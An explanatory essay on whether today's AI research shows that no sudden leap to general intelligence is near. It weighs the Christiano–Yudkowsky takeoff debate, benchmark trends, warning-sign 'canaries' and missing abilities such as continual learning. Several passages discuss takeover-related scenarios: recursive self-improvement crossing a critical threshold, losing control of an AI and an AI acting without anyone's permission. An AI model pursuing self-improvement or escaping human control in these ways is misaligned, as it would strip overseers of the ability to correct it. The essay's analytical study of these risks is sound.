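# Does the current state of AI research show that no sudden leap to general intelligence is near?

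## The claim, and what would count as a sudden leap

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers have long disagreed about how it would arrive. Some expect one more step in a long series of improvements, while others expect a jump that turns limited systems into generally capable ones in months or less. The answer affects how soon people need to prepare. Many people have ruled out a sudden leap in the near future because the AI of their own day makes silly mistakes and its test scores rise slowly. Critics reply that engineers can combine known methods in ways that quickly change what a system can do, and that earlier results may give little sign of the change.

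The reassuring argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Present AI systems fall well short of general intelligence.
2. Measured progress is modest, or at most steady.
3. Visibly faster progress would come before any leap to general intelligence.
4. So no such leap is near.

Premises 1 and 2 describe the state of research, so anyone can check them, and they can stop being true. Premise 3 is a general claim about how this technology develops, and no test score can establish it. The critics' point about combining methods is an objection to premise 3, so someone can agree with every complaint about today's AI and still reject the conclusion.

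Premise 3 is closely related to gradualism, the view that before any powerful AI exists, slightly weaker versions of it will exist and have visible effects. Christiano (2018) defended gradualism in *Takeoff speeds*, arguing that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to figure out than the thing itself.

Premise 1 depends heavily on the definition of AGI. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about using AI, defines it as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer. That leaves out physical work, dealing with people and, as Mollick admits, most actual jobs. The psychologist Gary Marcus has a much stricter standard. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, from August 2026, describes ten tasks he drew up with Miles Brundage, including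 writing Oscar-quality screenplays and making Nobel-worthy scientific discoveries. AGI had clearly not arrived by that standard. Yet in September, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the newsletter Latent Space reported that OpenAI's Greg Brockman said AGI had arrived.

Premise 2 rests mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare AI systems. A single score cannot show a jump without a series of earlier scores and some idea of where they were heading. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* uses "discontinuity" to mean an advance well above what past progress would have suggested. Its size is the number of years the same gain would have taken at the old rate. If scores on a test had risen by ten points a year and a new system then added thirty at once, that would be three years of progress in one step.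 AI Impacts found a discontinuity of a little over five years in computer chess in 2007.

The measure has two complications. First, extrapolating a trend takes judgment, and anyone who fits a straight line to a curve that bends upward will find jumps that are not there. Second, every count goes from zero to one at some point, which is infinitely many years of progress by this measure, so AI Impacts treats such cases separately. The number of AGIs will go from zero to one however smoothly the field gets there, so a sudden leap has to be judged by how capable the best systems were just before the first AGI.

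### Near, abrupt, and foreseen

Discussions of a "sudden leap" often conflate three questions: whether AGI is near, whether it would arrive abruptly, and whether there would be warning. Answering one doesn't settle the others. AGI might be only two years away and still arrive gradually, or it might arrive within a week forty years from now. Gradual progress gives no warning if the leading company keeps its results secret, or if people get used to each gain and stop remarking on it. An abrupt arrival need not surprise everyone, since engineers with a good theory could predict what a machine will do before they switch it on.

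The conclusion that no sudden leap is near would still be true if AGI arrived next year, exactly on trend. People who take comfort from it usually want the stronger conclusion that AGI itself is a long way off, which requires a further premise about how long it would take to reach AGI at the present rate of progress.

"Near" is also vague. *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress*, a 2025 reply to White House officials, complained that the officials rejected the idea of AGI arriving within a remarkably narrow window of time, then made policy as though it were decades away.

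The best-known sceptic about whether AGI would come with warning is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) recalled that in 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky concluded that "I don't see how to do it" feels the same whether the invention is fifty years away or two. These cases are hand-picked, and Yudkowsky concedes that people also said "decades away" when it was true. They give no reason to think that AGI is close, but they do count against using an expert's sense of difficulty to judge how far away it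 is.

### Large change without a break in trend

Growth at a constant rate can transform things within a year or two without departing from its trend. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* contains a simple model of this. In the model, AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output. Human output stays at 100, while AI output starts at a little over 1 and triples every year.

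| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth of total over the year | AI share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | – | 1% |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% | 4% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% | 10% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% | 25% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% | 75% |

In year 1 an economist who looks only at the total sees an ordinary year. Four years later the economy is doubling annually and AI does three quarters of the work. AI output has no discontinuity anywhere in the table, because it progresses at the same rate every year. But someone who had been extrapolating the total at 2% a year would think there had been a jump. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science that from any point on an exponential, the curve ahead looks impossibly steep and the curve behind looks "irrelevantly flat". The feeling of being at a turning point is therefore poor evidence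 of being at one, and the feeling that little is changing is no better as evidence that change will stay slow.

Takeoff is the usual word for the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. According to AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies takeoffs by duration: slow means decades or centuries, moderate means months or years, and fast means minutes to days. Christiano proposed an economic definition, under which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. (Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.) This use of "slow" misleads people because it includes an economy that doubles in four years and soon afterwards in one, which Bostrom would class as moderate. By comparison, an economy growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double.

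The economy in the table is almost exactly on Christiano's line between slow and fast takeoff. Its first one-year doubling begins in year 4, and over the four years before that the total rises from 101.2 to 200, just short of double. If human output grew by even half a percent a year, the four-year doubling would finish in time and the takeoff would be slow. If AI output quadrupled each year instead of tripling, the first one-year doubling would start earlier, when AI output is only half of human output. The total would have grown by about 50% in the preceding four years, so the takeoff would be fast. Both economies follow smooth exponentials, so the test separates them only by speed, and a takeoff can be fast without being discontinuous.

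The test also leaves a good deal out. World output reflects AI that businesses have put to work, so a laboratory could hold a far stronger system for months without changing the figure. Some of the outcomes people fear most, such as losing control of an AI or one country gaining a decisive military lead, could happen before growth statistics changed noticeably. The test also doesn't establish when a takeoff would begin, so a slow one may start next year or next century. Its result comes late, because until a four-year doubling is complete, nobody can rule out that a one-year doubling will come first.

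### Which state of research?

"The current state of AI research" changes every year, and people have drawn reassurance from several quite different states of it. In 2016 the reason was that AI systems were specialised. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), written by seventeen experts for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. It observed that each application took years of focused research and its own careful construction, and that no approach it had considered amounted to a general-purpose AI. A White House report from the same autumn described a "broad chasm" between the narrow AI of the day and general AI, which it put at least decades away. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) quotes that report, along with the signs of approaching AGI that researchers had named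 to the government. Two of these signs were a single method doing work that had previously needed several, and learning that carries over from one task to a range of new ones. Large language models have since shown a good measure of both, so some of the warning signs named in 2016 have already appeared.

By 2023, the reason given for expecting no sudden leap was that AI abilities improve smoothly. Some abilities had seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew, but Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford traced most of these apparent jumps to harsh scoring rules. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), Schaeffer concluded that if AGI emerges, "we should be able to see it coming." That holds only if somebody is tracking the right quantity beforehand, because a gentler scoring rule that researchers find afterwards comes too late to provide a warning.

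In August 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's special adviser on AI, noted in a post that the leading models were clustering at similar benchmark scores and that companies kept leapfrogging one another. He argued that this should not happen if one model were improving itself and leaving the rest behind. Lichtenberg (2025) reported the post in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*, and Marginal Revolution reprinted it with approval in *David Sacks is correct* (2025). The pattern is fair evidence that there was no single runaway leader as of that month, but much weaker evidence about the speed of the field, since five companies can accelerate side by side. Sacks allowed that the race was dynamic and that the picture could change. That October, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) reported a trial on real freelance projects in which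 the best AI agent produced acceptable work 2.5% of the time. Jones took this to suggest that AI could not replace people at work.

All these observers described the systems of their time more or less correctly. No leap followed at once, but that does little to show that their inference was sound, because someone who predicts every year that no leap is near will be right until the year one happens.

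### AI in December 2026

AI models have moved well beyond the chatbots that stumbled over arithmetic several years ago. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September model, reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics. It also describes a new proof that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 186 of each other. The best bound had been 246 for over a decade until a mathematician recently lowered it to 240. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out unfamiliar environments, the model scored 99.9%, up from a top score of 30.2% in late July, although OpenAI changed two settings in how it ran the test. According to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, solved two open problems in theoretical physics and can control physical robots on tasks it was not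 trained for. Given a single prompt by Mollick, it worked out how to reprogram a tiny USB keyboard and wrote six games for it. Mollick called it "almost" AGI, or "jagged" AGI, because AI still falls well behind people on important parts of many tasks, though simple errors are no longer the main problem. Judgment is one weakness. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, GPT-6.2 Astra, also from November, solves extremely hard problems and then misreads what its user wanted. Reliability is another weakness. On a test of analysts' work with real spreadsheets and reports, the same model answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Long, messy office projects were harder still in June, when The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with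 real knowledge work* reported that the best model at the time, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on just 3% of them. Anthropic has since replaced that model twice.

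## How much reassurance modest progress can logically give

Modest progress is evidence against a nearby leap only to the extent that it is less likely when a leap is near than when none is. It is strongly reassuring if obvious acceleration nearly always precedes a leap, but gives almost no reassurance if progress usually stays modest right up to the leap.

Suppose someone puts the chance of a leap to AGI in the next few years at 10%, and thinks that progress looks modest in 70% of cases before a leap and in 90% of other cases. These figures are made up, since nobody knows the real ones. Out of 1,000 such situations, a leap is near in 100, and progress looks modest in 70 of those. No leap is near in the other 900, and progress looks modest in 810 of those. Seeing modest progress therefore lowers the chance of a leap only from 10% to about 8% (70 out of 880). If progress looked modest before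 only 10% of leaps, the chance would fall to about 1% (10 out of 820). Much of the argument over sudden leaps is about whether the true figure is nearer to 70% or to 10%.

By the same calculation, fast progress raises the probability from 10% to 25% with the first set of figures and to 50% with the second. So anyone who took great comfort from slow progress a few years ago should be correspondingly alarmed by the results of 2026.

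The reassurance also doesn't simply add up from year to year. If each modest year were an independent observation, five of them would lower the 10% to about 3%, even with the weaker figures. But the years may all look modest for the same reason, such as a single missing component or a leading company that keeps its best results secret, and then the fifth year adds very little to the first.

### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

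Yudkowsky gave the best-known case for a figure at the high end. The title of *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* alludes to a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley. They let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, while students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted 10% of the time. Yudkowsky explains that people who see smoke are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but he argues that it helps because everyone then knows that everyone else knows about the fire. There may be evidence of approaching AGI, but the title means that the evidence will always be open to dispute, and that no sign short of a running AGI will make it respectable to act.

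Yudkowsky's claim that a breakthrough looks much the same from two years away as from fifty bears directly on the 70% and the 10%. There are more examples besides Wilbur Wright and Fermi. Ernest Rutherford, who knew as much about the atom as anyone alive, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from it as "moonshine" in 1933. Four years after the Wright brothers flew, respected intellectuals were still saying that heavier-than-air flight was impossible. Most of the world first learned of atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima.

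Yudkowsky takes up three reasons that heads of AI laboratories used to give for thinking AGI was far away: they don't know how to build it, their work is very hard, and their systems are still stupid. The first will be true of almost everyone until AGI is built, because the people who know the most determine when a breakthrough happens, and everyone else judges by their own knowledge. The second will always be true of people at the frontier, since nobody pays them to do easy things. The work also gets easier quickly as tools improve. Yudkowsky asked how many years ago the field's abilities with neural networks were limited enough that one graduate student today could reproduce any of them in a week, and the most common answer was five. As for the third, Yudkowsky thought that an AI that seemed clever in the ways researchers cared about would already be an AGI.

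In another story, most members of a conference panel agreed that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two panelists answered. One named a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking any, and the other named a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences whose pronouns take a little common sense to interpret. The best score then was between 50% and 60%. Yudkowsky concluded that people who cannot say what AI will be unable to do in two years should not be confident about what it will be unable to do in ten.

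Hand-picked cases can't show how often experts were right to say "decades", or how often they saw a breakthrough coming. Fermi is also an awkward example, because Yudkowsky grants that Fermi knew three months before the first reactor ran that it would work, so there was warning, but only for people inside the project. Inferring from a series of benchmark scores is also a different method from relying on an expert's sense of difficulty, and it might be better or worse.

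The panel did rather better than the story suggests. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 after the two years were up, scored 71% on Winograd schemas, so the cautious forecast seems to have held. Language models reached about 90% soon afterwards. Progress has also been more gradual than Yudkowsky expected. He imagined sceptics in the last years or months before AGI pointing out that no AI could hold a sensible conversation or write a computer science paper. AI can now do both, and most people still don't think AGI has arrived, so a good deal of progress has been visible beforehand. But Yudkowsky has been right that there is no agreed alarm, perhaps more so than he intended. Brockman and Mollick already disagree about whether AGI is here, so even a running AGI might not settle the matter.

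### Etzioni's canaries

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni thought that there would be clear signs. In 2020 Etzioni published an article in MIT Technology Review, according to *New article from Oren Etzioni*, asking what would alert people that superintelligence was around the corner. Etzioni called such signs canaries, after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of bad air. The Turing test would not do, because a machine that passed it would already be at human level. Victories at games would not do either, since people had done most of the work of framing the problem. Etzioni proposed four canaries:

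1. AI that formulates its own learning problems, as a person does who wants to drive, decides to take lessons, notices that parking is the weak point and practises it.
2. Self-driving cars that drive as well as people, including in odd situations.
3. AI doctors that can interview patients, weigh complications and consult other doctors.
4. Limited versions of the Turing test, such as a substantive conversation on a rich topic.

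Only the conversation canary has clearly died. Etzioni had told Amazon's Alexa that a trophy would not fit into a carry-on bag because it was too large, and Alexa could not say what to do. Any current chatbot can answer that and keep talking for hours. Self-driving cars have got part of the way. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* counts driving among AI's achievements, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but they don't yet go everywhere a human driver would. Given a goal, AI agents can now plan experiments, generate training data and train other models. That is a fair part of formulating a learning problem, though people still choose most of the goals. AI doctors remain the furthest off. Chatbots take medical histories and suggest diagnoses, but human doctors still do the job as a whole.

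Etzioni promised that when a canary collapsed there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"* replies that this is hard to reconcile with calling the canaries signs that a breakthrough is on the horizon, and compares his position to cutting the budget for disease control until a local outbreak begins. The promise is hard to check while AGI has not clearly arrived. But if AGI arrives in 2027, people will have had about five years since the conversation canary collapsed with ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Some would call that ample, but it is much less than the "decades" that Etzioni thought separated AI from the abilities of a five-year-old.

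The critic was far more worried than Etzioni but agreed that AI would probably not frame its own learning problems in any impressive way within ten years, and that AI doctors were a long way off.

A living canary, meaning a milestone AI hasn't yet reached, is reassuring only if AGI is very unlikely to arrive before that milestone is met, and the four canaries differ greatly in this respect. Driverless cars and AI doctors need licences, insurers and public trust as well as intelligence. Mollick's definition of AGI covers only work at a computer, so AGI in that sense could arrive with no driverless cars on the road. Conversation was a better choice, since it is hard to imagine a general intelligence that can't hold one, but AI can now converse, so that canary can give no further reassurance. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposed a method for identifying early warning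 signs, which is an improvement on one person's intuition. Even with a well-chosen milestone, we don't know how long after it AGI would arrive.

### Christiano's argument for gradualism

Canaries depend on somebody guessing the right milestones. Christiano offered a general reason to expect warning of some kind, whatever form AI takes. The argument in *Takeoff speeds* goes roughly as follows:

1. Powerful AI would be worth a vast amount of money, so many groups will be trying to build it.
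2. A slightly worse version of a thing is easier to work out than the thing itself. With many groups trying, somebody will therefore build a slightly worse version first.
3. An AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would still transform the world. It would bring growth almost as fast and military power almost as great.
4. So incredibly powerful AI will arrive in a world that weaker AI has already changed beyond recognition.

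Christiano argued for the second step in terms of money. If someone can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth someone's while to raise half as much, train an AI that would only transform the world, and earn enormous profits for six months. On this view, if economic growth rises from 3% a year to 3,000%, it will pass through 30% first.

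Humans are the obvious counterexample. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but build only simple things, such as tools for catching termites, so a small change in design seems to have produced an enormous change in ability. Christiano answers that evolution selected for survival and reproduction rather than usefulness, so usefulness could change abruptly. Engineers do select for usefulness, and will therefore tend to find each improvement as soon as it is available. Christiano similarly argues that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is excellent at it.

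### The debates of 2021

Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the argument in writing in autumn 2021. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as the successor to the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued the gradualist side against Yudkowsky beginning in 2008.

Yudkowsky doubted that the money would go to the right approach. Inventions often come from an odd prototype at the edge of a large field. The Wright brothers' aeroplane was a tiny part of the work then under way to improve transport, and a small team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built the Go program AlphaGo while other companies were spending billions on other kinds of software. Someone might therefore spend a billion dollars on the approach that leads to AGI before anybody else has spent a hundred million on it.

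Christiano accepted that the argument would fail if this were true. It assumes that the work leading to transformative AI will be in the mainstream, with far more people and money behind it than language models had in 2021. Christiano said that big jumps come mainly in neglected areas, and that computer Go had been neglected until a large laboratory took over from lone programmers. Yet the size of the jump in Go surprised even Christiano, who first estimated that later versions of the laboratory's program were about five years ahead of the old trend, then raised the estimate to ten after working through the figures.

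Yudkowsky and Christiano could not agree on what would count as a test. A system called EfficientZero learned Atari games from about two hours of play, perhaps a quarter of the experience the best comparable method needed. Yudkowsky thought this came close to refuting Christiano. Christiano replied that few people had worked on the problem, and he roughly guessed that the two previous years had brought fourfold and twofold improvements. Christiano's assumption about the mainstream has held up well so far, because the strongest systems of December 2026 grew out of large language models, the most crowded and expensive line of work in the field.

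Yudkowsky most strongly criticised the claim that a slightly worse AI would have nearly the same effects, arguing that a precursor can contain 95% of the technology and have almost none of the impact. An almost critical nuclear pile existed about an hour before the first critical one, but it produced no useful power. Similarly, the Wright brothers' prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. A reactor's behaviour depends on how many new fissions each fission causes on average. Over ten thousand generations, a reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its starting size if that number is 0.999, but grows about 22,000 times if it is 1.001. Yudkowsky suspected that self-improving AI would have a similar threshold, where a difference as small as 0.2% could have a very large effect.

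Christiano replied by asking how long any given AI would take to improve itself explosively with no human help. An AI that could do it in two hours must come after one that could do it in two years, and he guessed that the time would roughly halve each year. At that rate, the slower system would appear about thirteen years before the faster one and finish long before the faster one existed. Yudkowsky agreed about the order but doubted that the gap between them would be as long as two years. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who joined the discussion, identified the crux. The time for today's systems might as well be infinite, because they would never get there on their own. Yudkowsky expected it to drop from infinity straight to something short, while Christiano expected the first finite time to be long and then shrink. Christiano agreed that this was probably the main disagreement.

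Whether AI has a critical threshold depends on how self-improvement works, and general remarks about slightly worse versions cannot settle it. A reactor with a multiplication factor of 0.999 is only slightly worse than one at 1.001, but its chain reaction dies out while the other's grows. So the second step of Christiano's argument is sound, but the third does not follow from it. The third step needs separate evidence that AI lacks such a threshold, or that the economic rewards for falling just short of it are large. Christiano thinks that most technologies are like this and that nuclear weapons are at the far end of what is plausible. AI Impacts likewise sees no convincing reason to think a large jump is more likely in AI than in technologies generally, where such jumps are very rare. Yudkowsky complained that Christiano had only explained why the human case might not apply to AI, and had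 then gone back to assuming smooth progress as the default. The complaint is fair, but the human case shows only that abrupt gains in generality are possible, not that engineers using quite different methods will produce one.

Yudkowsky thought that even if weaker AI could have large economic effects, practical and regulatory obstacles would block most of them. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, but trials and approval take up the rest of the time. A car that copes with 99% of situations is worth almost nothing to a taxi company. World output might therefore stay on its usual course until an AI no longer needed anyone's permission. Christiano and Cotra answered that chips, data centres, factories and software face fewer restrictions than housing and medicine, and would adopt useful AI early. Christiano expected trillions of dollars of investment, and thought it very likely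 that world output would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe, though perhaps too late to help.

Growth has not come close to 10% yet. In 2021, Christiano would have taken this as real evidence that the most dangerous stage had not begun, while Yudkowsky would have seen almost no evidence in it. The example represents this disagreement with the 10% and 70% chances of seeing modest progress before a leap. Someone who gave Christiano's side an 80% chance of being right and Yudkowsky's 20% would expect modest progress before 22% of leaps. They would then put the probability of a nearby leap at 2.6%, more than twice a convinced gradualist's figure. Nearly two thirds of that 2.6% would come from Yudkowsky's view, even though they think it is probably wrong.

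The debates produced one clear wager. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, from early 2022, sets out Christiano's terms for a bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of gold-medal performance by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that both companies' systems reached the gold standard in July 2025, and that OpenAI said it had used general-purpose techniques. Yudkowsky came closer, but both had thought the result unlikely. Because he had given it about twice the probability that Christiano had, a neutral observer should move only from even odds to two to one in his favor. The result is also better evidence about the speed of progress than about sudden jumps, since AI could have reached gold through steady improvement that was faster than either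 of them expected.

### Warning without distance

Even if Christiano is entirely right that weaker systems will come first and the world will notice them, that doesn't determine when the process starts or how long it lasts. Even a takeoff that Christiano calls "slow" would take only a few years. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes Tom Davidson's model, in which progress is gradual and continuous. AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them in about three years, and significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. In this model, someone who waited to prepare until AI could do half of all jobs would have less than three years before it could do all of them.

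Gradual progress may even bring AGI nearer. If AI becomes useful well before it becomes general, it can speed up research on better AI and attract funding for it. If the leap is sudden, this help comes only late. For a problem of the same difficulty, the gradual path therefore tends to reach AGI first. For this reason, *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that people should stop using the word "slow", which readers will predictably take to mean "far off".

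Christiano's forecasts show that how gradually AI advances is a separate question from how soon it transforms the world. When he stated the Olympiad bet in 2022, he put the chance of AI powerful enough to do that by 2040 at 25%, and said that a win for Yudkowsky might raise it to 40%. A single exam result could thus have led him to expect such AI considerably sooner, even while he still believed that progress toward it would be gradual.

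## Missing pieces, and why combining known methods might cause a jump

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. He had worked out the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that two independent groups confirmed it the next day. It is now hard to argue that AGI must be far off because AI is bad at difficult things. People who doubt that AGI is near now argue more specifically that general intelligence requires several abilities language models lack, that bigger models will not supply them, and that nobody can say how long the research needed to develop them will take.

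Four abilities turn up on most versions of the list:

- Continual learning, which means picking up new knowledge and skills on the job without losing old ones.
- Data efficiency, or learning from a handful of examples where present methods may need thousands.
- Hierarchical planning, which means breaking a large task into smaller ones, and those into smaller ones still, and changing the plan when a step fails.
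- Reliability, since a worker who is right nine times out of ten still needs somebody to check everything.

### The case for the list

Continual learning is the missing piece that gets the most attention. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. Developers freeze these weights before releasing a model, so a chatbot that appears to remember its user is only looking up notes in a database. Later training on something new tends to overwrite what the model learned before. Researchers first noticed this "catastrophic forgetting" in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, from early 2026, reports that modern language models still suffer from it. The human brain seems to avoid it by storing new memories quickly and separately in the hippocampus, while the neocortex changes slowly.

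The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel bases much of his case for patience on this. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* quotes his argument that large companies haven't rebuilt their work around language models because it is hard to get humanlike labour out of them, not because the managers are stodgy. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) added that AI companies were paying a chain of suppliers to build practice environments where models learn to navigate a web browser or write financial models in Excel. If the companies were close to a system that learns as people do, he reasoned, they would not need to teach it such skills in advance. This is decent evidence of what they expected in the next year or so. It is weaker evidence of what they expected in the next five, because a company that expected a far better learner in 2028 would still want to sell a model that could use Excel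 in 2026.

AI systems have long appeared to learn less efficiently from data than people do. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, studied 971,000 recorded human games before it began to practise against itself. At ten minutes a game, that is more than eighteen years of continuous play. As for reliability, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2023 that a lack of it would be the most likely reason if language models disappointed economically. Because errors compound, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task without a mistake only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it does so 90% of the time. An improvement that barely shows on short tests can therefore let a system usually succeed at long tasks it used to fail, although sceptics cite compounding errors as a reason to expect a long wait for general intelligence.

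Some sceptics argue that nobody can put a date on the solution to continual learning. They draw on the physicist David Deutsch's point that anyone who could predict the content of a future discovery would already have made it. That seems right, but it means the solution could come in 2060 or next spring, so it doesn't support the few sceptics who have called AGI within seven years almost impossible.

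### What 2026 did to the list

The complaint that AI learns inefficiently from data has weakened the most. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra needed 51.7% fewer actions per level than human players on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar environments. Its near-perfect score there depended on OpenAI's own software for running the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* recorded 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000, with the standard software, which lets a model carry forward notes it has chosen to keep. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the yearly competition on ARC-AGI-2, an older set of visual puzzles, rose from 24.03% to 91.25%, with methods that include adapting the system while it works on the test. The foundation that runs these benchmarks warns that closed puzzles with fixed rules do not capture the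 open-ended real world. The systems were also trained on enormous amounts of data before they attempted any of the puzzles. The remaining complaint is that AI acquires its general knowledge wastefully, which concerns cost as much as ability.

It is now harder to say that AI lacks hierarchical planning. Alpöge and Claude's proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and work on that scale requires dividing problems into parts and those parts into smaller ones. It is less clear how much of the planning Claude did. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that this ability does not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so a model might solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Reliability has improved but remains a weakness, as GPT-6.2 Astra's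 uneven results on repeated attempts at office work suggest.

Continual learning has changed least, though companies have found many ways to work around the lack of it. They give a model a long context window, which is the text it can use at once, up to about two million tokens (pieces of words) in some models. They let it search outside documents. They also attach small sets of new weights to a frozen model, which Transformer likens to putting sticky notes in a cookbook. The notes work for small changes, but turning a cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual would take far too many of them.

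Google tried a deeper change with Nested Learning, a November 2025 design that combines fast weights that change immediately with slow weights that hold steady. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the idea was not a breakthrough and was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". Google tested the design in a model with at most 1.3 billion weights, when its best model had perhaps a trillion, and did not test whether it could acquire new skills in real settings. Liu thinks a human-level learner would also have to gather its own training data and work out what problem it was trying to solve.

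Other researchers are far more hopeful. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence. Yet he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with a method he helped develop, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Sutton has founded a company to build such systems, so his claim deserves somewhat less weight. Douglas's prediction looks likely to fail, since in October Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* still described models that do not update their underlying knowledge when they encounter something new.

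That article is about Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of DeepMind, who in April named continual learning, memory and consistency among the problems still to solve. But he expects AGI within two or three years. Sceptics and optimists can therefore agree on almost the whole list of problems while disagreeing about how long each will take to solve and how much of AGI must wait until it is solved.

### One missing piece

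Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), treated a missing ability as a reason for alarm. He described the speed of progress as optimisation power, the skilled effort that goes into improving a system, divided by recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement. Recalcitrance can fall suddenly. If human-level AI is slow to arrive because programmers lack one key insight, the first AI to use that insight might go from below human level to far above it, skipping the levels in between.

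Bostrom also imagined a program with two parts, one that uses specialized methods for particular problems and one that reasons generally. The program uses whichever answer is better. As long as the general part gives worse answers, improving it doesn't improve the program's results. Once it overtakes the specialized methods, the results improve as fast as it does. An observer who watched only the results would see a stall and then a surge, even though the general part had improved steadily throughout.

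To make the first idea more exact, suppose that capability is the product of five components, each scored from 0 to 1. If four score 0.9 and the fifth scores 0.05, overall capability is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05, or about 3.3%. Raising the fifth component to 0.9 would increase the total to 59%, eighteen times as high, with no change in the other four. Raising those four from 0.9 to 0.95 instead would increase the total only to 4.1%, so years of successful work on them can look like very modest progress.

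Gradualists can accept this model and still argue that the fifth component won't jump from 0.05 to 0.9 overnight, because worse versions of it will come first. If it passes through 0.2 and 0.5, overall capability passes through 13% and 33%. The last column of the table gives the result if capability is instead the average of the five components.

| Fifth component | Whole, as a product | Whole, as an average |
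|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3% | 73% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 90% |

The intermediate stages are themselves large steps. If the overall figure had been rising by two points a year, the step from 3% to 13% would equal about five years of progress, the next about ten and the last about thirteen. People would notice plenty of change if these steps were spread over a decade, but if they all came within six months, hardly anyone would have time to act, even though the gradualists would have been right about the order of events.

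Developers' incentives support the gradualist view. Raising the weak component from 0.05 to 0.1 doubles the product, while raising one of the others from 0.9 to 0.95 increases it by only 6%. Developers who know this will work on the weak component first, which fits Christiano's general argument that profitable improvements come early. But this reply holds only if a partly working version of the component is possible and useful. Continual learning probably meets that condition, since a model can forget a little less, but an insight may not if half of it produces nothing.

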